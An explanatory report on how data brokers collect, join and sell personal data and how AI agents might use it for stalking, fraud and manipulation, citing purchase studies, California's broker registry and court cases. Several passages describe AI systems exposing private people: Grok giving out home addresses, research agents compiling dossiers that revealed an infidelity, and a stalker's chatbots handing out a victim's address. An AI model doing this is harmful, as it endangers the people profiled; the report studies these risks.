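# Broker-sold personal data and AI agents in targeted manipulation and harassment

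## Data brokers, AI agents and the harms in question

A data broker is a business that collects and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. *DROP for data brokers*, a guide from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, or CalPrivacy), quotes a nearly identical definition from state law. The agency's *Data Broker Registry* gives an example in which a broker buys a list of a dating app's recent sign-ups from the developer and sells it to a gym looking for customers, though the people on the list never dealt with the broker.

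Under the CPPA's regulations, a person has a "direct relationship" with a business only if they intend to interact with it, so a firm that collects data straight from someone who never meant to deal with it is still a broker. Writing to a broker to exercise a privacy right does not create a direct relationship either. A company with ordinary customers can also be a broker if it sells data about them that it collected outside their dealings with it. That probably helps explain why General Motors and T-Mobile appear alongside little-known firms on California's list of more than 500 registered brokers, which Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026) describes.

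The most detailed official account of how brokers work, the US Federal Trade Commission's *Data Brokers* (2014), is more than a decade old. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered nine brokers to explain their business, and the report sets out their answers. The brokers drew on government records, public web pages and commercial sources such as purchase histories and warranty cards, but they got most of their data from other brokers. They then added their own inferences, such as an interest in boating for someone with a boating licence.

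To combine all this in one file, a broker must perform identity resolution, which means deciding which records from different sources describe the same person and joining them. Some of the nine brokers required a strict match of name and address. Others accepted near matches, so a fact about "Jane Doe" at 123 Main Street could end up in the file of a "Jane Dae" at that address. The resulting profile is a set of facts and inferences about one person from several sources, some of which may be about somebody else. Two of the brokers kept no standing profiles. They stored long lists of events and built a profile only when a client's query required one, which is roughly what an AI agent does with the open web.

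### Four kinds of broker and their customers

People-search sites sell or display a named person's addresses, phone numbers and relatives to anyone who looks that person up. Krebs (2024), in *A Close Up Look at the Consumer Data Broker Radaris*, described a network whose reports also list addresses and phone numbers for the person's relatives and associates. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *What are data brokers and people search sites?* says that customers include private investigators, the police, the media and people looking for lost friends, and that some people use the sites for stalking. In 2014, the FTC found that these brokers did not establish why a customer wanted the data and generally did not check how the customer used it. They relied on terms of use that prohibited unlawful purposes, and some never asked the customer to agree to those terms. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*,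 an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, found that the sites still rarely run serious background checks.

Marketing-list sellers deal with businesses. A client can request a list of people with particular traits, or supply its own customer list and have the broker add information to it. Lenders, retailers and advertising firms all bought such products from the brokers in the FTC study. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) names Disney and General Motors among the buyers from one large broker, whose files included estimates of things like how much a person drinks. Buyers sign contracts that limit how they may use the data. For products other than people search, several of the nine brokers also did some screening, such as speaking to the would-be client, checking its business address or reading its website. A few also used questionnaires, site inspections and audits, and had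 dropped clients who broke their contracts. Most of these checks establish that the client is a real business, but they are less useful for predicting what it will do with a list of, for example, people short of money.

Location-data brokers sell records of where mobile phones have been. The FTC's study did not cover them, but about 110 of the brokers on California's list told the state that they collect precise location, according to Bloomberg Law. There appears to be no uniform check on buyers. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) opens with a Belgian reporter, Nicolas Baudoux, who got two weeks of phone-tracking data free from a US broker. He and his colleagues could identify people in it, including someone who worked at Baudoux's newspaper. People can be identified even if the data doesn't include names,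 because few people share the same pattern of places and times.

Identity-verification and risk firms sell to banks, phone companies, government bodies and others who need to know whether a customer is who they claim to be. Often the client receives only a risk score or a statement of whether the details match, without the underlying file. Brokers in the FTC study used Social Security numbers to produce these results but did not pass the numbers on to clients. Some also supplied questions for the bank to ask the customer, such as a mother's birthday, on the theory that a thief with a stolen wallet would not know the answers. Krebs points out that people-search reports, which another part of the industry sells, could help someone answer such questions.

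The four categories overlap. Three of the nine brokers sold both marketing and risk products, and brokers regularly sold most product types to other brokers. Contracts may forbid resale without permission, but the FTC still judged it virtually impossible for a consumer to trace how a broker had obtained a particular fact.

### Practical obscurity

Much of what people-search sites sell was already public, and brokers often say so in their defence. Sherman responds that to see a paper record, a stranger had to know roughly where the person lived, visit a government building, complete the request and perhaps wait. Finding the same address in a broker's listing takes a name and perhaps an approximate age, and the stranger can do it from anywhere in the country. Practical obscurity is the privacy people have because public facts about them are scattered and take effort to collect. Nobody designed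 it as a protection, and it weakens whenever those facts become easier to collect.

Combining facts also reveals information that no single source contains. Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender together are enough to single out 87% of the US population, though each alone describes thousands of people or more. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) takes this result as its starting point. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote dossiers on volunteers, and for one of them it dated a current relationship and a past one. Neither date meant much alone, but together they showed that the relationships overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed an infidelity that had seemed well hidden.

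Courts in the United States and Europe have given this idea some legal weight. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government could withhold a private citizen's rap sheet, a compiled criminal record, to preserve its "practical obscurity", even though the separate entries were public at county level, according to the press-freedom group RCFP. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. Paleka and colleagues read the ruling as recognizing that a search engine can invade privacy by gathering facts, even when every source is public. The American decision concerned what the government must release on request, and it placed no duty on a company that collects and compiles the county records itself.

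### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot without tools answers from patterns its language model learned in training. It usually has little information about a private person, and what it produces may be out of date or invented. An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes several steps with tools such as web search, without a person directing each step. The user sets a goal. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it judges the goal met or gives up. It uses what it finds on one page to decide what to look for next, much as a human researcher would.

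Tools can let AI agents do much more than search. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes agents on company computers that run commands, read and write files, and act with the user's privileges. Such an agent could in principle use any account its user holds, including a paid subscription to a people-search site.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and one search may be enough for a simple question. Sherman discusses a test by the technology site Futurism in which the chatbot Grok gave out correct home addresses of private individuals and cited a data broker as the source of at least some of them. Agents matter more when the answer has to be pieced together from several sources.

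About one in five websites turned away agents that declared themselves as AI, according to *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), so an agent may be unable to read a given broker's pages. This barrier is weak, though, because it depends largely on the name an agent gives, which the site cannot verify.

### The harms

Doxxing is publishing or passing on someone's private details, such as a home address, to expose them to harm. Stalking is repeated, unwanted following, watching or contacting that causes fear, though legal definitions vary by jurisdiction. The two often occur together because stalkers need to find their target, and doxxing can reveal the person's location to many hostile strangers at once. Sherman writes that abusers have used people-search brokers for decades to find and attack their victims, most of them women, and that people intent on political violence have begun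 to do the same.

In spear phishing, an attacker writes a deceptive message for one recipient using facts about that person, usually to obtain money, a password or access to a computer system. Personalised persuasion fits a message to the recipient's traits, beliefs or circumstances to change what they think or do. Much ordinary advertising does this. Such persuasion becomes manipulation when it relies on deceit or exploits a weakness such as debt, loneliness or illness.

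These harms require different data. A stalker wants an address or a pattern of movements, and an old address may be useless. A fraudster can make good use of the names of a target's relative and employer. Persuasion relies on inferred traits, which are the main product of marketing-list sellers, and a wrong inference does the sender little harm beyond a wasted message. Evidence about one kind of broker and one kind of harm therefore may not apply to others.

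### The chain from sale to harm

The worry about brokers and agents together depends on a sequence of events, any of which might not happen.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | A broker sells or displays data about a person without an effective check on the buyer | Test purchases, state registries, court records |
| Access | An AI agent obtains the data, and the model behind it does not refuse the task | Tests of deployed models |
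| Joining | The agent matches the data to other traces of the same person and draws correct inferences | Experiments in which agents profile consenting people |
| Action | Someone uses the profile, and it makes the harm easier or more likely | Recorded cases; experiments on phishing and persuasion |

A refusal occurs when a model declines a request that its developer's rules or training treat as harmful. Some responses fall between refusing and fully complying. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), the chatbot answered one profiling request by outlining how an investigator would combine public records, social media and broker listings. This is evidence that the model can identify brokers as useful sources, but not that an agent retrieved anything from one.

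Recorded cases, by contrast, can document a real victim and a real broker, but many predate AI agents, so a human did the searching. Attempts to cut the supply of data through removal services, deletion laws or bans on sale offer a different test. If agents can still find the same facts after the data disappear from brokers, the harm did not depend on the sale.

That possibility is the central difficulty with this subject. An experiment can show that agents profile people accurately and cheaply without showing whether brokers had any part in it. Paleka and colleagues limited their agent to sources that anyone can query online, and *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) also used only publicly available data. Lermen and colleagues re-identified people behind pseudonymous accounts from what they had posted. These studies are strong evidence for the joining link, but none of them isolates what a broker's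 file would have added. The results could even count against the brokers' importance, because an agent that does so well on the open web may not need to buy anything.

Research needs to measure how much broker data add to an agent's success beyond what it would find on the open web. The direct way is to run the same agent on the same people twice, once with broker sources and once without. Even then, the two kinds of source are hard to separate, because free people-search listings are on the open web, and brokers copy much of their material from public records that an agent might reach directly. The effect will also vary by person. An agent can find plenty about somebody with a long trail of posts, talks and published work, but for a private person who posts nothing, a broker's listing could be most of what there is to find.

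A stalker who wants one address can already type a name into a people-search site, so an AI agent saves them a few minutes at most. An agent helps more when the listing is out of date, when several people share the name, or when someone wants to send a convincing message to each of a thousand people.

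## What brokers sell: evidence from purchases, registries and court cases

A Duke University team spent a year finding out what a stranger can buy from data brokers (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*). The team asked 12 US brokers for data on American service members, veterans and their families, and bought eight lists from three of them, paying a little over $10,000 for about 50,000 records. Every list included names, postal addresses and email addresses. To see whether brokers treated foreign buyers differently, the team bought five lists using a US web domain and three using a .asia domain with a website hosted in Singapore.

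| Seller and buyer's domain | People listed | Price per record | Fields beyond name, address and email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3, US | 5,000 on active duty | $0.20 | Branch or agency, type of job |
| Broker 3, US | 5,000 relatives and friends of military personnel | $0.20 | None |
| Broker 3, US | 15,000 military personnel | $0.22 | Fifteen health conditions |
| Broker 4, US | 5,000 on active duty | $0.125 | Mobile number |
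| Broker 6, US | 4,951 on active duty near Washington, DC | $0.213 | Age, income, net worth, credit rating, religion, party, marital status, children at home |
| Broker 3, .asia | 5,000 service members and veterans | $0.32 | Mobile number |
| Broker 4, .asia | 5,000 service members and veterans | $0.12 | Mobile number, age, home value, interest in politics and gambling |
| Broker 6, .asia | 5,048 service members and veterans | $0.25 | Net worth, credit rating, religion, ethnicity, ages and sexes of children |

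The brokers offered far more data than the team bought. One sent a list of about 740 variables. Another sent a 31-page brochure with about 400, including gun enthusiasm, tobacco use and an "assimilation code" that sorted people by whether they spoke English. Sensitive fields cost little extra. The second broker quoted about 21 cents for a name, email address and phone number, plus half a cent for an interest in gambling and 1.5 cents for a credit rating.

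Buyers choose people by trait rather than by name, so such a list is useful to a fraudster who wants several thousand gamblers with bad credit but of little use for targeting one particular person. Bulk discounts also favour the fraudster. Broker 6 charged 20 cents a record for 2,500 people and one cent a record for 1.5 million or more.

The brokers' checks on buyers varied a lot. By the team's count, five brokers, including all three that sold it data, made no real check beyond payment details. Broker 4 wanted to verify the buyer by phone, but offered to skip this if the team paid by bank transfer. Two other brokers balked because the buyer had no website or did not look like an established company. Broker 6, which sold data on religion and net worth, said its own rules barred it from selling health data on the armed forces, but the team got health data from Broker 3.

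The buyer's .asia domain made little difference. A sales representative at Broker 4 complained that the firm could not vet the buyer. The representative withheld income and credit data but sold the other fields. The broker later suggested that the buyer take 100,000 records at once, since the buyer did not plan to contact anyone.

These foreign purchases are weaker evidence than they look, because the Singapore website openly identified the group as part of Duke and the wire forms carried the university's mailing address. The invoices for the American purchases also carried Duke's address. A broker that noticed had some reason to be less cautious. The study therefore shows that several brokers hardly asked who was buying, but not how they would have treated a buyer with no reputable institution behind them.

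Joanne Kim, also at Duke, did a similar study of mental health data, published earlier in 2023. Kim contacted 37 brokers; 26 replied, and 11 were willing and able to sell, according to Legal Reader. Prices ran from $275 for 5,000 aggregated records to $100,000 a year for a subscription, according to The Hustle's *Your mental health data could be for sale*. Aggregated records give figures for groups, such as how many people in an area have depression. Other offers covered individuals. The Daily Dot reported that the data could include names and home addresses, and that one broker asked six cents each for 435,780 records. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy described the vetting of customers as seemingly minimal.

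These were offers, so they are less informative than the military lists. Without the files, nobody can tell whether a "depression" label came from a diagnosis, an app's questionnaire or a guess based on someone's shopping. Selling even an accurate label can be legal, because the main US medical-privacy law covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not brokers that got their data elsewhere.

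### What brokers tell California

California's registry covers many more firms than any researcher could buy from, but in much less detail. It listed about 570 brokers by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026), and 2026 was the first year in which brokers had to report in detail what they collect and who receives it. The entries describe business done in 2025, according to CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry*.

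According to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), brokers must state whether they collect precise location, biometric data such as face or fingerprint measurements, reproductive health data, immigration status, union membership, sexual orientation, gender identity or data on minors. They must also state whether they sold data to, or shared it with, federal or state governments, law enforcement, developers of generative AI, or a "foreign actor", which means the government of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or an organisation based in one of those countries.

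In March 2026, roughly 110 brokers, about a fifth of the list, reported collecting precise location. In early 2024, The Record counted 79 out of 480, along with 25 that handled reproductive health data and 24 that handled data on minors. The number of brokers collecting location data may have risen, or more of them may have registered and answered correctly. Bloomberg Law reported that the 2026 list includes lesser-known firms that collect biometric and reproductive health data. Epsilon, a large marketing company, also reported collecting reproductive health data.

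Thirty-two brokers sell to developers of generative AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026). Almost nothing is public about how the developers use the data. They might train models on it, in which case details about a private person may be hard to extract, or they might let models look up records on demand, which would be far more useful to anyone trying to find someone. The list of brokers gives a small hint about this use. Nine of the brokers that reported foreign sales also reported sales to AI developers. Several of those nine, including PitchBook, Moody's and Brandwatch, are best known for company data or social media monitoring, and neither business deals mainly in home addresses.

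Brokers can get these declarations wrong. EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) named 33 brokers that had reported sharing data with foreign actors, five of which had also reported collecting precise location. Within three days, seven of the 33 told EPIC that they had filled in the form incorrectly, and one of them said it did not collect precise location either. EPIC noted that other brokers may have made the opposite mistake and left out foreign sales.

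Even a correct entry gives only a yes or a no, without recording which data went to whom, or how much. Selling company profiles to a bank in Shanghai and selling phone locations to the Chinese government would both count as "foreign actor". The registry also misses firms that never registered, so its counts are best read as minimums. In May 2026, Michael Macko, California's head of privacy enforcement, doubted that all brokers had registered, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026).

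### Location data

Sherman and colleagues spoke to two firms that sell location data but did not buy any. Both firms collected the data through software development kits, ready-made code that app makers build into their products. When someone opens such an app, the code can record the phone's location and send it to the broker with a device ID, a number that stands for the phone. Both firms described data collected this way as anonymous.

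Broker 9 said it would not sell data around military bases, schools, hospitals or abortion clinics, but could not say how wide the protected area was. By contrast, Broker 8, which worked on security and policing, explained that it would be easy to tell where people lived, even on a base, from where their phones stayed. It also offered to add habits and interests, inferred from location, to a list of named people. Sherman and colleagues concluded that the firm must be able to match device IDs to names, whatever it called the data.

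The Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against several such companies. In 2022 it sued Kochava, alleging that the firm sold data that could be used to trace phones to clinics, places of worship and shelters. In January 2024 it announced a settlement with X-Mode, its first ban on a broker selling sensitive location data. According to the agency's complaint, X-Mode had supplied a research company with data on people who had visited particular kinds of doctors' offices around Columbus, Ohio. Settlements with Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla that included similar bans followed in December 2024, according to the Washington Post's *AI, huge hacks leave consumers facing a perfect storm of privacy perils* (2024).

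A settlement ends a case without a trial, so most of the detail in these cases comes from the agency's allegations. Those allegations are consistent with what the brokers told the Duke team on the phone. The cases mainly concern what the companies collected and sold, with much less detail about what happened to particular people as a result.

Brokers also buy data from carmakers. According to Stanford HAI, General Motors sold its customers' driving data to brokers, which turned it into risk scores for insurers, and some drivers then saw their premiums rise or lost their insurance. CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) reports a resulting civil penalty of $12.75 million in California. The path from sale to harm is short and fairly clear in this case, but the harm was financial and the buyers were ordinary businesses.

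### Lists of likely victims

The Justice Department's cases concern brokers that knew what their customers were doing. The department accused Epsilon, KBM Group and Macromark of deliberately selling lists of vulnerable older people to deceptive marketers, as the Washington Post noted. Prosecutors charged Epsilon with conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. EPIC describes a decade of sales covering millions of elderly people, some with Alzheimer's disease or dementia. Epsilon settled in 2021 for $150 million, under an agreement that deferred prosecution. KBM reached a similar agreement, and Macromark pleaded guilty.

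Fraudsters mail letters that promise a prize or a personal prediction in return for a fee. Most people throw these letters away, so mailing them to everyone loses money. Brokers find the people who are likely to pay, using the same method they use for charities and catalogues. They start with people who have answered similar letters, so victims of one fraudster become prospects for others, and then look for more people with the same habits.

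This is about the strongest evidence available that broker data can make a crime easier, because the data determined who received the letters. It also shows that a broker's contracts and screening offer little protection when its own staff want the sale. But the frauds used paper mail and needed neither detailed knowledge of victims' lives nor an AI agent. An agent could write a different letter to each person on the list.

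Brokers still sell advertisers lists that would suit a fraudster. Datamasters, a reseller in Texas, bought and resold data on millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions, and also offered "Senior Lists", according to Baird Holm's *California brings new enforcement actions against data brokers*. California fined it $45,000 for failing to register and made it stop selling Californians' data. Baird Holm describes the lists as a product for targeted advertising, and the case was not based on any fraud.

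### How brokers join records

Most of these products depend on identity resolution. The example below uses an invented person, Marisol Vance, who married and moved house last year.

| Source | Name | Address | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter file | Marisol Vance | 18 Alder Court | Female, born 14 March 1987 |
| Warranty card | M. Vance | 18 Alder Ct. | Mobile number |
| Utility account | Marisol Reed | 402 Quarry Road | The same mobile number |
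| Mail-order account | Marisol Vance | 18 Alder Court | Buys large-print books |

A broker's software first standardizes the records, for example by changing "Ct." to "Court" and separating first names from surnames. Testing every pair among 340 million people would take about 58 quadrillion comparisons, so the software then compares only records that already share something, such as a phone number, or both a postal area and the start of a surname.

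Next the software scores each pair of records. Agreement on a detail counts for more if strangers rarely share it. Two random people have the same sex half the time, so a match on sex is very weak evidence. A full birth date would match by chance in about one in 29,200 pairs if birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years. A matching mobile number is stronger evidence still. Disagreements lower the score, though the software may allow for a changed surname or a typing error. If the total passes a threshold the broker has chosen, the software combines the records into one file.

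The warranty card matches the voter record on surname, initial and address, and matches the utility account on phone number. The software therefore joins all three, even though the voter record and the utility account have no surname, address or phone number in common. This chaining makes a broker's file useful for finding someone who has moved. A firm that also has location data can look for a phone that is regularly at the new address, 402 Quarry Road, overnight and add that phone's movements to the file.

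The software also adds a mail-order account that belongs to Marisol's mother, who has the same name and still lives at Alder Court. The match score was based on the assumption that two people rarely share a name and an address by chance, which doesn't hold for families. Marisol's file now includes a taste for large-print books, and the broker's next model may infer from it that she has poor eyesight at 39. A higher threshold would have kept her mother's account out, but it might also have excluded Marisol's new address, because the utility account is under another surname. The broker has to choose between the two kinds of mistake, and in advertising a missed customer often costs more than a wrong guess.

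### How many people three facts single out

Data without names can also often be linked to a person. The standard example uses sex, birth date and ZIP code (the US postal area), the three facts behind Latanya Sweeney's estimate. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. Multiplying by about 33,000 ZIP codes gives 1.9 billion combinations for 340 million people, or 0.18 people per combination on average.

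Even with an average of 0.18 people per cell, not everybody would be unique. If people fell into the cells at random, about 84% (e^(−0.18)) would be alone in theirs, and the other 16% would share a cell with at least one other person.

Real populations are also spread unevenly across ZIP codes. The average ZIP code has about 10,300 residents, but most people live in larger ones. In a ZIP code with N residents, the chance of being unique is roughly e^(−N/58,400).

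| Residents of the ZIP code | Expected number of others with the same sex and birth date | Chance of being unique |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 10,300 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 27,000 | 0.46 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 1.03 | 36% |

Ages also cluster. A ZIP code with a university or a barracks has thousands of people born within a few years of each other, so some cells hold many people and others hold none.

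Published estimates differ by more than people who quote them tend to admit. Sweeney's 87% came from the 1990 census. Philippe Golle repeated the exercise in 2006 with the 2000 census and got 63%, which is what the formula gives for a ZIP code of 27,000 people. Population growth explains only a few points of the gap. If the 1990 population of about 249 million were spread perfectly evenly over the same cells, around 88% of people would be unique, so 87% is close to the maximum possible. Real populations are spread far less evenly, so Golle's figure looks more realistic. If the same pattern still holds, population growth since 2000 would have lowered it to about 57%.

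Even by the lower estimate, most people who are not unique are easy to identify, because they share the same three facts with only one or two others and almost any further fact will tell them apart. The lists in the Duke study had many such facts, as well as names, which make the calculation unnecessary. The three-fact estimate matters for data that a seller calls anonymous because it has removed the names.

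### How often the data are wrong

The lists that Sherman and colleagues bought give reason to doubt that brokers know people as completely as they advertise and as their critics often assume. In Broker 6's list of service members around Washington, 72% were Republicans, compared with 34% in survey data on the military as a whole. Women made up 51% of the list but only about 17% of the military. The researchers suggested that the broker had drawn on one segment of the military. The list may also have included many spouses.

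Some records contradicted themselves, for example by listing two children in one field and three in others. Religion was blank for 52% of the people on Broker 6's second list. In the health data, about 86% of people had no condition marked, so the buyer paid around $1.55 for each person with at least one. One person was marked as having all fifteen conditions, from asthma to Alzheimer's disease, which looks like an error.

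Brokers vouched for the accuracy of their data, but the Duke team could not measure how many entries were true because it did not contact anyone on the lists. Broker 3 promised at least 90% accuracy and ran its email addresses through checking services, but the team saw no sign that it checked the other fields. Broker 6 offered inferred marital status for a few people and described the inference as very reliable.

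Giridhari Venkatadri and colleagues (2019) showed Facebook users the attributes that brokers had supplied about them for advertising, and the users rated more than 40% as not at all accurate. Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield (2019) tested audiences that brokers sold to online advertisers and found that the brokers identified men correctly only about 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

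Both studies are several years old and concern advertising traits, many of them guesses about the person behind a browser or an account, so their error rates should not be applied to home addresses. An address usually comes from a public record, and a firm that mails catalogues soon learns when one is wrong. But addresses go out of date. If about one American in twelve moves each year, a list that nobody updates could have the wrong address for up to a third of people after five years. Service members move more often.

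A list with mistakes can still do harm. A fraudster who posts 10,000 letters can still succeed if 4,000 of them rely on wrong guesses. Someone who turns up at an old address in a rage may frighten or hurt whoever lives there now. But errors do weaken the claim that a broker's file reliably shows how a particular person thinks, especially for inferred traits, which personalised persuasion would need.

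### AI search on top of identity data

Companies have begun to build AI agents that search this kind of data for professional investigators. Thomson Reuters sells one called CLEAR Investigate. According to the company's product page, *AI investigation tool*, the user types a question in plain language, and the system searches the company's data sources and the open web and returns an answer with links. Flock, which runs a network of cameras that read number plates, has built a tool for the police that can also draw on commercial identity databases. WIRED examined the tool's prompts, and 14 of them need no plate, name or description, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. An officer instead enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool finds matching vehicles or people and can attach names and addresses.

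Clearview AI, whose face-recognition system compares a photograph with a huge collection of images from the public internet, is testing something similar. WIRED reported on the prototype, called InquiryIQ, in September 2026. It starts with a face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, according to *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, Lacsina's summary of the WIRED report for Gulf News. Clearview says this assistant would save analysts repetitive searching and leave a clearer record of how they found things. The company had not released it to the police, and said a human would have to verify what it found.

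A person who searches five databases by hand sees the near misses, such as a second Marisol Vance with a different birth year. An agent may choose between the two and return a paragraph that doesn't mention the choice, though links to the sources help if the reader opens them.

The three products differ as evidence about brokers. InquiryIQ searches the web, so any broker data it finds would probably come from open people-search listings. Thomson Reuters and Flock combine AI with commercial records, which suggests that they expect professional customers to pay for more than the open web provides. But Thomson Reuters owns the records it is promoting, and a sales page is weaker evidence than a test of the same agent with and without those records. All three products are for organisations such as police forces and corporate investigators, so a private stalker would have to use a general-purpose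 agent and whatever people-search subscription they could buy.

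## Recorded cases of stalking, harassment and fraud

People bought information to find victims long before AI agents existed. In 1999 Liam Youens, who was stalking a New Hampshire woman named Amy Boyer, repeatedly ordered information about her from Docusearch, an internet investigation company. On 15 October he drove to her workplace, shot her dead as she left, and then killed himself. Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued the company. Because neither side disputed the main facts, *Remsburg v. Docusearch et al* (2002), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, lists the date and price of each order.

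| Order placed in 1999 | What Youens asked for | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Date of birth | $20 | Birth dates of several other Amy Boyers |
| 30 July | Social Security number | $45 | Supplied on 2 August from a credit agency's file |
| 3 August | Employment information | $109 | Nothing found; money refunded |
| 20 August | Employment information again | $109 | Workplace address supplied on 8 September |
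| 6 September | Current location | $30 | Home address supplied on 7 September |

After the refund, Youens had spent $204, and the process had taken 41 days. The home address told him little, because he had sent it to Docusearch himself in July to help it identify the right Amy Boyer. Her workplace mattered far more, because he went there to kill her. Docusearch's first attempt to find it failed, and the company eventually got it from a subcontractor who phoned Boyer and lied about who she was and why she was calling. A search of existing records might never have produced it.

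Checking the buyer's identity would not have helped much, because Youens gave his own name and address and paid by credit card. One of Docusearch's owners phoned him on the day of the first order, perhaps to verify it, but later could not remember the reason for the call. Youens also kept a website that referred to stalking and killing Boyer. Docusearch did not know about the site, and the court could not tell from the record whether anyone could have found it through a search engine.

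A federal judge asked New Hampshire's highest court whether a broker has a legal duty to the person whose information it sells. Writing for the court in *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch*, Dalianis (2003) answered that it does. Because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results of selling personal information, the seller must take reasonable care not to put the person whose information it sells at unreasonable risk, especially when it doesn't know the client or why the client wants the information.

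The court also held that the sale of Boyer's Social Security number could support a claim for invasion of privacy if a jury found the intrusion offensive enough, but that the sale of her work address could not, because anyone can see where a person goes to work. The work address, which probably mattered most to the killer, therefore had the least protection as private information, although the general duty of care still covered its sale. The lie on the telephone could violate the state's consumer-protection law.

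The ruling applies only in New Hampshire. The court answered questions of law and did not decide whether Docusearch had been careless or whether the sale caused the death, and the parties later settled. Youens paid twice to find out where Boyer worked, which suggests that he had no easy way to find out himself, though he knew where she lived and could perhaps have followed her to work. EPIC's *The Amy Boyer Case* quotes him as writing that it was "obsene" [sic] what one could learn about people online.

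### Attacks on public officials

In July 2020 Roy Den Hollander, a lawyer who had brought a case before the federal judge Esther Salas, went to her home in New Jersey dressed as a delivery driver. He shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. Salas has since said that the gunman had compiled a file on her life and routines, and she has campaigned against the open sale of judges' addresses. New Jersey's Daniel's Law is named after her son.

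Den Hollander killed himself before anyone could charge him, so no criminal trial examined where he had found the address. Salas's account is good evidence that he assembled a profile, but it doesn't establish how much came from a broker and how much from public records or his own watching. The public record supports calling the attack a data-broker killing, as people often do, much less firmly than it does for Boyer's death.

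In June 2025, a gunman in Minnesota killed Melissa Hortman, a state representative, and her husband Mark, and wounded the state senator John Hoffman and his wife. The FBI searched an SUV driven by the accused man, Vance Boelter, and found a handwritten list of 11 data brokers. According to The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker’s alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025), the writer had noted which sites were free and how much a user needed to know about a person to search for them. Notebooks in the vehicle named more than 45 state and federal officials. 404 Media's *The people search sites in the suspected Minnesota killer's notebook* adds that Hortman's home address appeared next to her name.

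The Minnesota Star Tribune wrote that it was unclear whether Boelter had used the people-search sites or other public sources, but some reports went further than the evidence. Gizmodo's *Alleged Minnesota shooter used data brokers to find lawmakers' addresses*, for example, treated the use of brokers as established. The notebook that listed the brokers also contained a remark that most American property records are public, and Hoffman had published his own address on his legislative website, as Newstalk ZB's *Minnesota shooting targeting political figures renews calls for online privacy laws* points out. A list of brokers shows that its writer was interested in them, but it would take a payment, an account or a browsing history to show that a particular address came from one.

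Legislators are also a poor guide to what happens to private people, because many publish their addresses or have to give them when they run for office. A broker may add little to what anybody can find, but could still save time for someone with a long list of targets. PBS NewsHour's *Minnesota shooting suspect had a list of dozens of potential Democratic targets* (2025) reported dozens of apparent targets, including officials in at least three other states. An AI agent could do much of the work of looking up that many people, though no one has reported that Boelter used one.

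According to the same report, the gunman also went to the homes of two other legislators that night, one of whom was on vacation. An address doesn't show whether anyone is home. Phone-location data might, but nothing in the published evidence suggests that the gunman had any.

### Chatbots in two stalking prosecutions

James Florence, a computer specialist from Massachusetts, harassed women he knew for about 16 years. He hacked their accounts, impersonated them and posted fake nude images of them with their names and home addresses. Some of the images were made with AI and others with ordinary photo editing. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison that July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine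 Years* (2025).

The case is unusual because Florence used chatbots to target one woman, whom the court papers call Victim 1. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he used the woman's name, picture and personal details to create at least three chatbots on two platforms. For example, if a stranger asked the chatbot where "she" lived, it could reply with the woman's real address and an invitation to come over, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which Florence accepted as true.

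Florence already had the information, including a photograph of the woman's driving licence, and entered it into the chatbots, which found nothing new about her. The chatbots could then give out her address in a conversation that a stranger might mistake for a real woman's consent. Posting an address puts the victim at risk from readers who already want to misuse it, but a chatbot that appears to flirt and then invites the user over could also send someone to her door who believes that she has asked him to come.

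Nobody knows whether or how often that happened. The woman received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers. But Florence had also posted her details on at least 15 websites, and the statement does not link any message to a chatbot.

Florence had also set up alerts on what prosecutors called a "data aggregating website" to notify him when the biographical details of two other women, Victims 3 and 5, changed. The statement does not name the website or mention a purchase. Judging by the description, it was probably a people-search site, and the alerts would have helped him keep track of a woman who moved house or changed her name. Victim 5 had been friends with him for almost 20 years and had considered him a close friend for much of that time, so he had many other ways to learn about her.

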